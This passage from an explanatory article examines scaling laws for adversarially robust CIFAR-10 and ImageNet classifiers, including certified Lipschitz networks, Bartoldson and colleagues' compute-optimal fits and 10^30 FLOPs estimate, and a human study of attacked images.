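Here x is compute, data or network size. As x grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error settles at a. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this formula so that the slope can change along the way:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

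Each factor in the product adds one bend, or "break". The constant dᵢ sets where the bend occurs, fᵢ how gradual it is and cᵢ how much the slope changes. On a benchmark of ordinary image classification, the formulas were fitted to results from smaller training sets and used to predict the error at larger ones. The formula with breaks extrapolated best on 69% of the tasks, and the pure power law on fewer than 3%.

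An appendix to the same paper contains what is probably the earlier scaling fit for adversarially trained networks. Caballero and colleagues took ImageNet ResNets that Xie and Yuille had already trained, plotted their error under a 20-step PGD attack against the FLOPs of a forward pass, and held back the largest scale to check the extrapolation, which they call accurate. Xie and Yuille trained all their networks for 110 epochs against a 30-step attack, so training compute was roughly proportional to the compute of a forward pass. In effect, the appendix fits robustness to training compute, with only depth varying.

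The fit is still weak evidence. The default curve in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, with one break, has six constants, and Xie and Yuille's series from ResNet-152 to ResNet-638 has five networks. Unless the appendix uses other networks too, the curve would fit nearly any smooth series. The fit also may not predate the paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* first appeared in October 2022, 14 months before that paper, but its current version cites work from 2023, so the appendix could be a later addition. Regardless, Debenedetti and colleagues went further by training networks for the purpose and varying the whole recipe.

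### Accuracy with a proof

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so some researchers build networks whose robustness on a given image can be proved. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every alteration within the limit, which makes it a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, used 1-Lipschitz networks to study the effect of dataset size. In these networks, when the image moves by some ℓ2 distance, the list of class scores moves by at most the same distance. Prach and Lampert guarantee this by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. The layers' bounds multiply, so the bound for the whole network is also 1.

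If an attacker can change the image by at most ε, the list of scores can also move by at most ε. The attacker does the most harm by lowering the correct class's score by ε/√2 and raising its closest rival's by the same amount, which shrinks the correct class's lead by √2 · ε. If the lead is larger than that, no allowed change to the image can change the answer. At the usual limit for this work, ε = 36/255, the lead has to exceed 0.2. Checking this takes one forward pass and doesn't require running an attack.

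That limit is less than a third of RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and about a twelfth of the size of an attack that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so certified scores shouldn't be ranked with leaderboard scores. The method needs specially built layers because the product of the layers' bounds in an ordinary network is usually so large that the proof covers only tiny changes.

### Five points for each doubling of the data

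Prach and Lampert trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They kept compute constant by training for more epochs on smaller subsets. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. At that rate, ten times the data adds about 17 points.

Increasing compute alone helped much less. Training for longer on the same images raised certified accuracy at first, but it then levelled off. Debenedetti and colleagues used a different perturbation limit and a different measure, so their 1.4 points can't be compared directly with the 17, but both studies found that extra compute without extra data improves robustness little.

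The straight-line relation with the logarithm of dataset size fails at both ends, as experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100 show. With very little data, CIFAR-100 networks stay near chance level and the curve is almost flat. The curve flattens again as MNIST networks approach 100%. Across the three datasets, the curve looks like an S, with CIFAR-10's 50,000 images on the steep part.

Prach and Lampert offer an intuition for the logarithm, though not a proof. If the answer for a test image depends on the few training images most similar to it, the chance that the n-th training image is one of those few when it is added is proportional to 1/n. Summing 1/n over the dataset gives a logarithm, so each doubling adds about the same number of useful images. They also measured how quickly the nearest training image gets closer as CIFAR-10 grows. From that trend, they estimate that a method relying on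 nearest neighbours alone would need at least 10³¹ images for the typical neighbour to be within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

To go beyond 50,000 images, Prach and Lampert used up to a million images generated by Wang and colleagues and trained for 3,000 epochs on every set, so compute grew with the data. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains shrank as the data grew and the network stayed the same size. The fixed network size is one likely reason, and Prach and Lampert add that generated images may be of lower quality than real ones. The best 1-Lipschitz network of the time reached 78.1% using a million generated images and a more carefully designed training method. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that generated images add up to eight points of certified accuracy and argues that the gains from adding more are unlikely to continue indefinitely.

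### Why an accurate classifier can be easy and a robust one hard

Prach and Lampert went further than Schmidt and colleagues by constructing a case in which the number of samples a robust learner needs grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in each data point. All but one of the coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a class to each combination of them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign indicates the class.

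For a training set of 50,000 points, the construction uses 22 large coordinates and one tiny one. An ordinary learner reads the tiny coordinate and is always right on unperturbed inputs. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a very small change, so a robust learner has to know the rule that maps the large coordinates to the label. That rule is a table with one arbitrary entry for each of about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the table and the learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

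CIFAR-10 has something in common with this construction, although photographs are not arbitrary tables. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The components after the first 512 carry about 2% of the variation, too little for a person to notice much. A standard network trained on only these components still classifies 85% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network reaches a certified accuracy of 9%, no better than guessing. Robust networks can't rely on such faint patterns, because an attacker can erase them. They have to learn from the strong patterns, which generalise poorly from 50,000 images. The first 16 components carry 72% of the variation, yet a standard network trained on them classifies only 43% of test images correctly.

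Capacity did not limit certified accuracy at this scale. One of Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a perturbation limit of 1, seven times the usual limit, but did far worse on test images. They expect larger networks to help once the dataset is a few orders of magnitude larger.

### Growing the certified networks

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained certified networks with up to two billion weights, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so the proven bound on robustness loosens very little from layer to layer. Earlier methods for keeping matrices orthogonal were slow, but an update rule that needs less computation made the larger networks possible.

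In training on CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million weights raised certified accuracy at a perturbation limit of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Beyond 256 million weights, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. With generated images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%, and also raised it at the larger limits.

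They also varied width and depth separately on 400 ImageNet classes, at a limit of 1. The weight counts here are approximate:

| Weights | Certified accuracy when widening a 32-layer network | Certified accuracy when deepening a network of width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

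Each time the number of weights is doubled by widening the network, certified accuracy rises by just under two points, with no sign of levelling off, whereas extra depth stops helping after 64 layers. Accuracy again grows logarithmically, this time with network size, and the growth is slow. On the full set of 1,000 classes, doubling a network from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at a perturbation limit of 1, and from 40.3% to 41.2% at a limit of 36/255.

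## Compute-optimal adversarial training and the cost of human-level robustness

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted robust accuracy to compute alone, so their power law can't show whether additional compute is better used on a larger network or on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size, the number of training images and image quality separately, and included each as a variable in their formula. They used the formula to find the best way to allocate a given amount of compute, and trained the network that now leads RobustBench. They also estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, but the evidence for this estimate is much weaker than the evidence for their recommended allocations.

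### Eight networks and seven sets of images

The eight networks are WideResNets with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues trained them on synthetic CIFAR-10 images from seven sources. Five of the sources are the diffusion model EDM run for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps. Fewer steps give worse images, and the FIDs are 35.54, 14.26, 6.79, 2.48 and 1.82 respectively. The other two sources are PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models with an FID of 1.76, and Discriminator Guidance, which uses a second network to steer generation towards realistic images and has an FID of 1.65.

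For four of the sources, they trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and for the other three on 5, 10 and 30 million. These 232 combinations of network, source and number of images, plus one run on 300 million images, make 233 runs. Each network saw each image once, apart from a few accidental repeats, so the number of images D is also the length of the training run.

The training recipe comes from Wang and colleagues, with ten PGD steps per image and the TRADES loss at β = 5. Only the batch size and learning rate changed, depending on the size of the dataset. The fitted quantity is the same TRADES loss, measured on the CIFAR-10 test set under a 40-step PGD attack, so it combines performance on clean and attacked images.

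Training compute follows a simple rule:

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

N is the number of weights. The constant can be checked from figures given earlier. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights and takes 10.5 billion FLOPs for a forward pass, or about 290 per weight. The ratio is this high because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. An adversarial training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, and 27 times 290 is about 7,800. The rule was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 measurements. The usual constant for language models is 6.

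### The formula

The main fit, which the paper calls Approach 2, adds a quality term to a formula from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term is the loss that a larger network could remove, and the second is the loss that more images could remove. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality. Quality enters through two of the constants:

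B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Since ε is positive, worse images raise the loss floor, from 0.48 for hypothetical images with an FID of zero to 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 and 0.67 at 6.79. Since ζ is negative, worse images also make B′ smaller, so adding more of them helps less. Going from 5 million to 100 million images lowers the loss by 0.11 at an FID of 1.65, but only by 0.08 at 6.79.

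These are the three terms for images with an FID of 1.65. The last column uses a conversion from loss to accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted separately:

| Weights | Images | Network term | Image term | Floor | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5 million | 0.158 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 0.936 | 55.6% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.731 | 71.0% |
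| 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.695 | 73.7% |

In the last row, the floor makes up four fifths of the predicted loss. Larger networks and more images can remove only the remaining 0.134, which corresponds to about ten points of accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the runs with the best images, then held those fixed and fitted ε and ζ to runs with three of the EDM sets. The fitted model also predicted the loss well for the PFGM++ images and the six-step EDM images, neither of which they had used in the fit. Its fit was poor for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

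The formula also agrees with older experiments. Going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 should reduce the network term by about 0.04, for a gain of 2.9 points. In papers that trained both sizes with the same recipe, the measured gains were 2.2 to 3.5 points. Prach and Lampert found that gains from extra images fade when the network stays the same size, which also fits the separate network term, although they measured certified accuracy.

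### How to split a budget

A fixed budget fixes the product N · D. Writing K for FLOPs/7822, the number of images is K/N, and the part of the loss that depends on N becomes:

A · N^(−α) + B′ · K^(−β) · N^β

A larger network shrinks the first part but leaves compute for fewer images, which raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

α · A/N^α = β · B′/D^β

At that point, making the network 1% larger helps exactly as much as adding 1% more images. Solving for N and D gives:

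N* = G · K^a and D* = K^b/G

Here a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β), and G = (αA/βB′)^(1/(α+β)). This is the compute-optimal split.

Because α and β are almost equal, a and b are both close to one half (0.48 and 0.52 in the paper). Doubling either the network size or the number of images cuts its own term by about 15%, so a compute budget 100 times larger should go into a network about ten times larger and about ten times as many images. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance for language models.

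The compute needed to reach a given loss changes little near the optimal network size. A network half that size reaches the same loss if it trains on a little over twice as many images, which raises the training compute by only about 10%. With the published constants, a network three times the optimal size needs about 25% more. A smaller network also uses less compute each time it runs, so the extra training can easily be worthwhile.

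### Two other ways to fit the same runs

Approach 1 assumes less about the shape of the curve. For each set of images, Bartoldson and colleagues found the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, then fitted power laws to the network sizes and numbers of images that produced those losses. For the worst images, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the number of images as the 0.27 power. With 100 times the compute, the best network would be 29 times as large but train on only 3.5 times as many images. For PFGM++ images, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43, much closer to an even split.

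Approach 3 was meant to handle all seven sets of images with one formula:

L = A/N^α + (B/D + (Q · FID)^(κ/β))^β + E + ε · log(1 + FID)

The new part is inside the bracket. B/D shrinks as images are added, but the term with the FID does not, so beyond some point more images of the same quality hardly help. With the fitted constants, that point is roughly 300,000 images for the worst set and a little over a billion for the best. These figures are rough because small changes in the rounded constants change them a lot, but they explain why one set of constants can describe both kinds of data.

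The paper presents the three approaches as mutually supporting, and on budgets they are. All of them call for smaller networks and more images than Wang and colleagues had used for the previous record, and with good images they all give a fairly even split. They are much further apart when extended to 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 40,000 times the compute of a 316-million-weight network trained on 100 million images:

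| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, PFGM++ images | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same as accuracy | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Floor at an FID of zero | None | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The same as accuracy | – | 90% | 87% |

Approach 1 fits a pure power law, which has no floor. By 10²⁵ FLOPs its predicted loss is below 0.56, the lowest loss that Approach 2 allows with PFGM++ images. A pure power law must eventually fail because it predicts that loss approaches zero, so the two formulas with a floor are more plausible. But the training runs don't determine where the floor is.

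### Testing the advice

Bartoldson and colleagues tested their advice by training new networks at sizes between the recommendations of the different approaches. They mixed one real CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones. The earlier record holder, from Wang and colleagues, is included for comparison, and its compute and that of the largest run come from the rule above:

| Network | Weights | Training compute | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
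|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | About the same | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WideResNet-82-8 has 79 million weights, less than a third of the older network's 267 million, and is 0.9 points more robust. That gap is well above the spread of about 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. With the same compute budget, the smaller network can be trained on about 340 million images and the larger one on 100 million.

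It is less clear how much of the 0.9 points comes from the better split. If both networks had used the same images, the formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points. But the new network trained on up to 300 million different images from three generators, while the old one reused 50 million from one generator. The greater variety and slightly better quality of the new images probably account for the rest. A cleaner test of the split is to compare the new networks with one another at the older record's budget, where AutoAttack accuracy fell as the networks grew.

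Another network reached 71.7% after training on 300 million generated images and no real ones, with each image used only once. It still beat the older record, which had used real images as well.

The WideResNet-94-16 is the best test of the formula outside the range of data used to fit it. It trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique, and took about six times the compute of a 316-million-weight network trained on 100 million images. The formula predicts 73.7% accuracy under PGD, or about 72.7% under AutoAttack, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. Rounding in the published constants could account for the one-point error. The formula predicted a gain of about 2.5 points over the WideResNet-82-8, and the actual gain was 2.1.

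These tests support the formula up to a little under one order of magnitude beyond most of the runs used to fit it. It has passed a fair test as a guide to the next training run, but nobody has tested it as far out as the plateau and the 10³⁰ figure require.

### Where the plateau near 90% comes from

The abstract of the paper says that robustness grows slowly and then levels off at 90%. Two extrapolations produce this number. One is the floor of Approach 2 for perfect images, a loss of 0.48. The other turns loss into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the best points of the runs with Discriminator Guidance images:

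accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

At a loss of 0.48, the line gives 89.8%. It fits the measured runs closely, with an R² of 0.98, but the lowest loss among those runs was probably about 0.73, judging by the formula, so the conversion extrapolates far beyond the data. The line also passes 100% at a loss of 0.34, so the actual relationship must bend somewhere. If it starts to bend above a loss of 0.48, the estimated plateau would change.

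The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Approach 3 puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, and this small difference lowers the limit to 87%. Refitting Approach 2 with every run included changes the plateau less, giving a floor of 0.49 and a limit of 89%. Bartoldson and colleagues had left out 12 of the 40 runs behind the main constants. In those runs, a network with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, and small networks underfit such sets.

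Even this limit assumes a generator that doesn't exist. With the best images in the study, Approach 2 levels off at about 84% and Approach 3 at about 79%. These ceilings are more relevant in practice because they are what the present recipe could reach with the available images. All figures are for 40-step PGD, and AutoAttack accuracy would be about a point lower.

Bartoldson and colleagues think the plateau is real because it matches a separate measurement to within a point. They asked three people to classify the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would get 90.46% of all attacked test images right. Some of the attacked images no longer show their original class, which is a good reason to expect a ceiling below 100%. The close match is weaker evidence, because Approach 3, which was fitted to more of the runs, gives a plateau nearly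 four points from the human figure.

### 10³⁰ FLOPs

According to the paper, reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. "Unlimited" here means as many images as the budget calls for, all with an FID of zero. The predictions of Approach 2, with the best split at every budget, show how slowly the curve rises on the way there:

| Training compute | Accuracy, images with FID 1.65 | Accuracy, images with FID 0 |
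|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² FLOPs | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | 81.6% | 87.4% |
| 10³⁰ FLOPs | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

When the network and the images grow in the best proportion, the removable part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.117. Ten times the compute removes about a quarter of it, and halving it takes more than 350 times the compute. Perfect images would help far more than any realistic increase in compute. At 10²¹ FLOPs they add 4.5 points, a gain that would take more than 100 times the compute with today's images.

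At 10³⁰ FLOPs, the best way to divide compute between model size and data is to train a network of about 2.8 trillion weights on 45 trillion different images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

Taken literally, the curve never reaches human performance, because its limit of 89.8% is below the 90.46% estimated for people. So the 10³⁰ has to mean the point where the curve comes close enough, and the answer changes enormously with the meaning of "close":

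| Distance below the 89.8% limit | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs |
| 1 point | 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOPs |
| Half a point | 6 × 10³² FLOPs |

The published estimate corresponds to stopping about one percentage point short. With the same formula, allowing a gap of two points makes the estimate several hundred times smaller, and allowing only half a point makes it several hundred times larger.

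### 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 or AMD MI300 processors about 3,000 years. That is 9.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ processor-seconds in total, so the estimate implies that each processor performs about 420 trillion operations per second.

Nvidia rates an H100 at about 495 trillion operations per second in TF32, the reduced-precision number format the paper assumes. At that rate the job would take about 2,600 years, so the 3,000-year figure implies that the processors run at about 85% of their peak speed. The figure is right to the nearest thousand years or so and, if anything, too low, because real training usually runs at a smaller share of peak speed.

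A training run of 10³⁰ FLOPs seems less out of reach when compared with language models than with robust image classifiers. The WideResNet-94-16 used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 4% of the paper's estimate for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, and language models have since become much larger. Epoch AI, which tracks training compute, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That estimate dates from September 2025 or earlier, since RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it that month. Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026) gives a newer figure second-hand, a New York Times calculation from October 2026 that puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷.

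The estimated 10³⁰ FLOPs for human-level robustness is therefore about 2,000 times the compute of the Grok 4 run and about 1,000 times that of the GPT-6 Astra run. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs a little over four years after GPT-6 Astra, though a lack of chips, power or money could easily stop this growth sooner.

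The job requires 75 million processor-years. The global stock of AI processors in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), would need about five years to finish it. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that growth continued, the job would take under two years.

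In 2024, human-level robustness seemed impossible because the paper estimated it would take thousands of years of computing. It now looks possible but far too expensive, since nobody is likely to spend 1,000 times the budget of the largest language model on classifying tiny images into ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues are therefore still right that better algorithms and architectures are needed.

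### How much the estimate can bear

10³⁰ FLOPs is almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, and the paper's measurements span about four. The fit has a constant for each factor it varies, but those constants also depend on the many factors that Bartoldson and colleagues held fixed.

The fit doesn't account for architecture. It uses only WideResNets and describes each one only by its number of weights. Huang, Wang and colleagues showed that WideResNets with similar numbers of weights can differ by about six points in robust accuracy, depending on which layers hold the weights. Transformers are a stronger test of whether architecture matters. The best CIFAR-10 network of Wu, Song and colleagues is a transformer with 302 million weights, trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million images by the usual count. For a WideResNet of that size and images with an FID of 1.97, the formula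 predicts about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack. The transformer reached 74.97%, even though it saw each generated image several times, which should have been a disadvantage. By the formula, a WideResNet would need roughly 20 times the compute to gain those three points.

If an independent test confirms that result, then within about a year of the paper, a change of architecture had provided the same benefit as a more than tenfold increase in compute. The rule of 7,822 FLOPs per weight and image also doesn't apply to transformers.

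Bartoldson and colleagues also used the same training loss for every network, with the weight on the robustness term fixed at β = 5, although Wu, Chen and colleagues had found that the best weight grows with width. The largest networks in the fit may therefore have been trained with too small a weight, which would make the benefit of size look smaller than it is. The effect is hard to estimate because the fitted loss also contains β = 5.

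Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by FID, which isn't always a good guide to robust accuracy, as StyleGAN2's images had shown. FID probably orders the seven sets here so well because they come from closely related generators. The scale therefore works for one family of generators, and nobody has come near an FID of zero.

The FLOPs rule leaves out the compute for generating the images, which took up to 20 diffusion steps each. This would hardly matter for a network with trillions of weights, since the training step takes so much more compute. It matters more for small networks, where the advice to use a smaller network and more images makes generation a larger share of the total compute.

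The attack stayed fixed while the networks grew. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which studies text models, points out that attackers also do better with more compute, so results against a fixed attack can change when the attacker scales up too. This is probably less of a concern for CIFAR-10, because stronger attacks have rarely reduced the measured robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks by much. But a network with trillions of weights, trained with ten attack steps, is far outside the range of networks on which AutoAttack has been checked.

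Bartoldson and colleagues say their findings need testing on other data and networks, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. An equal split between network and images could be general, since language models show it too, but the floor is almost certainly not. It depends on how many test images an attack can spoil, which must vary with image size, the classes and the perturbation budget.

### Later work on the limit

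Nobody seems to have refitted these scaling laws or published a revised version of the 10³⁰ estimate. Later papers mostly cite the conclusion. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, for example, cites it alongside the conclusion of Debenedetti and colleagues as evidence that scale alone does not fully solve the problem in vision. A few other papers study the limit with different methods and reach different conclusions.

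Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use the Bayes error to estimate an upper limit on any classifier's certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero if some images could truly belong to more than one class. A robust classifier must give the same answer for every image in a box around the input, so it also loses accuracy on images whose boxes overlap the ambiguous region. For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, they put the limit at 67.49%. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%.

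This is hard to reconcile with RobustBench. The WideResNet-94-16 withstands AutoAttack on 73.71% of images at 8/255, a budget four times as large, and a classifier's robust accuracy cannot fall as the budget shrinks. Either AutoAttack misses successful attacks on many images or, more likely, the limit is too low. On a two-dimensional toy problem with a known distribution, the theoretical limit was 85.72% and a trained network came within 1.5 points of it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun had to estimate the density of each class in 3,072 dimensions from the available images, and such estimates are very unreliable in so many dimensions.

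*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) supports the opposite view, that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The paper measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The regions of allowed perturbations around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on these images.

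The measurement rules out one explanation for a low ceiling, that CIFAR-10 contains contradictory examples within the attack's reach, but it does not refute the plateau. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 only means that two pictures differ by at least 54 grey levels in at least one colour value, so they could otherwise look alike. A picture can also stop looking like a horse long before it becomes identical to a photograph of a dog in the dataset. And even if a robust classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn it from a practical number of images, as the constructions of Schmidt and colleagues and of Prach and Lampert showed.

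Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, question whether a score of 90% would amount to human-level vision. They study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and change the pixels along the gradient until the network's confidence passes that threshold. They then measure how many independent directions the samples vary in. For an undefended WideResNet-28-10, the samples vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions. Photographs of one class vary in only about ten.

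Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues, more robust networks had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had about 250. Most of the networks' samples still looked like noise to people. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and only in the classes with the fewest directions.

The sampling method may exaggerate the gap a little. It starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so it mostly finds images close to noise. The 90% threshold is also higher than the 60% to 70% confidence that robust networks usually show on real photographs. Even so, a network could match people on the attacked test images and still classify static as horses. Robust accuracy only covers small boxes around 10,000 photographs, and the scaling laws don't predict how networks behave outside them.

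## How well people classify the attacked images

RobustBench marks a classifier's answer on an attacked picture against the label of the original. If the original shows a horse, the correct answer after the attack is still "horse". That is fair as long as people can still see a horse, and at 8/255 they usually can. But if the attack changes the picture until everyone sees a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong and one that answers "horse" is marked right. Such a picture is an invalid adversarial image, because it no longer shows its original class. If an attacker could make one out of every tenth test picture, a classifier that always agreed with people would score 90%, and a classifier could score higher only by disagreeing with them.

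### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images among the failures of their best network, the WideResNet-94-16, which misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked versions of those 2,629 images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They also sorted the unaltered versions, so each person judged 5,258 images, in batches of 100 over several days. GPT-4 acted as a fourth rater for the attacked versions only.

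On average, the three people recognised the original class in about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked pictures, or 63.7%. GPT-4 recognised it in 1,160, or 44.1%. To get a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that every rater would have been right on all the pictures that the network got right:

average person: (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4: (7,371 + 1,160) / 10,000 = 85.31%

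They then counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original class, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. One confident answer was enough because confident people were usually right, whereas a single hesitant answer could be a lucky guess. This left 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid pictures, about 280, deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In their examples, the attack made a horse look like a dog and a cat look like a bird, though the original photographs show no trace of the new animal. The other 440 or so are ambiguous and show no clear object.

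Weaker attacks can also make images ambiguous to people. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step PGD attack used in training to one picture of a horse, and the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training presumably rewards the network for answering "horse" to some pictures that people would call dogs. Bartoldson and colleagues did not count how many training images this affects.

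### How much of the shortfall comes from the attack

The average person missed 954 pictures, which is the 9.54 points between 90.46% and 100%. The attack did not cause all of these errors, because the raters also misread some of the clean versions. According to the paper, average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. It doesn't spell out whether that means percentage points or a relative fall, so there are two ways to work out the clean errors:

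| Reading of "25% lower" | Accuracy on clean versions | Clean versions misread | Share of the 9.54 points | Left for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 88.7% | About 300 | 3.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Relative fall | 84.9% | About 400 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |

Between a third and two fifths of the shortfall is therefore unrelated to the attack, if people who misread a clean picture also misread its attacked version. Without those errors, the human score would be about 93% to 94%.

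People's errors on clean pictures don't limit a network, since the best undefended models get almost every clean CIFAR-10 image right. This makes 93% or 94% a better estimate of the ceiling from the human data than 90%. The near-perfect match between human accuracy and the 90% plateau predicted by the scaling laws is partly a coincidence.

People found these clean pictures hard because the set was not a random sample. It includes all 632 test images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged, so roughly a quarter of the 2,629 "attacked" pictures were probably unaltered. In that case the entire drop in human accuracy came from the other 1,997, where accuracy would have fallen by about 28 to 33 points. That is a large effect for a change of at most eight levels per colour value.

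The assumption about the remaining 7,371 pictures favors people. The average drops by 0.74 points for every 1% of them that a person would misclassify.

There were only three raters, all from the team that wrote the paper. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably helped them. They also knew that the pictures came from an attack, because the web page they used was headed "Guess the perturbed image!", and the page reported how often their answers agreed with the network's. It is hard to say which way this pushed the results. The count of 727 also depends on the number of raters. One confident correct answer is enough to make a picture valid, so thirty raters would probably have left fewer invalid pictures than three did. Requiring a majority would have left more.

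The attack also targeted the network, not the people. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their figures measure how visible the original class remains, not how well people would do under a direct attack. Networks are often far more accurate on images made to fool a different network than on images made to fool them. So 90.46% is an upper limit on the robust accuracy of these raters, and GPT-4's 85.31% doesn't mean that GPT-4 is more robust than the network that scored 73.71%.

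For the same reason, an attacker may be able to make more than 727 of the pictures invalid. The attack was only meant to make the network fail, and nobody searched the other 7,371 pictures for a change within 8/255 that would mislead a person. If such changes are common, the ceiling could be well below 93%. The study shows fairly convincingly that the ceiling is below 100%, but it doesn't determine its value.

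### Rescoring the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid pictures out of the benchmark. That shrinks the test set from 10,000 pictures to 9,273:

| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 correct, 73.71% | 7,371 correct, 79.49% |
| Average person | About 9,046 correct, 90.46% | About 8,945 correct, 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

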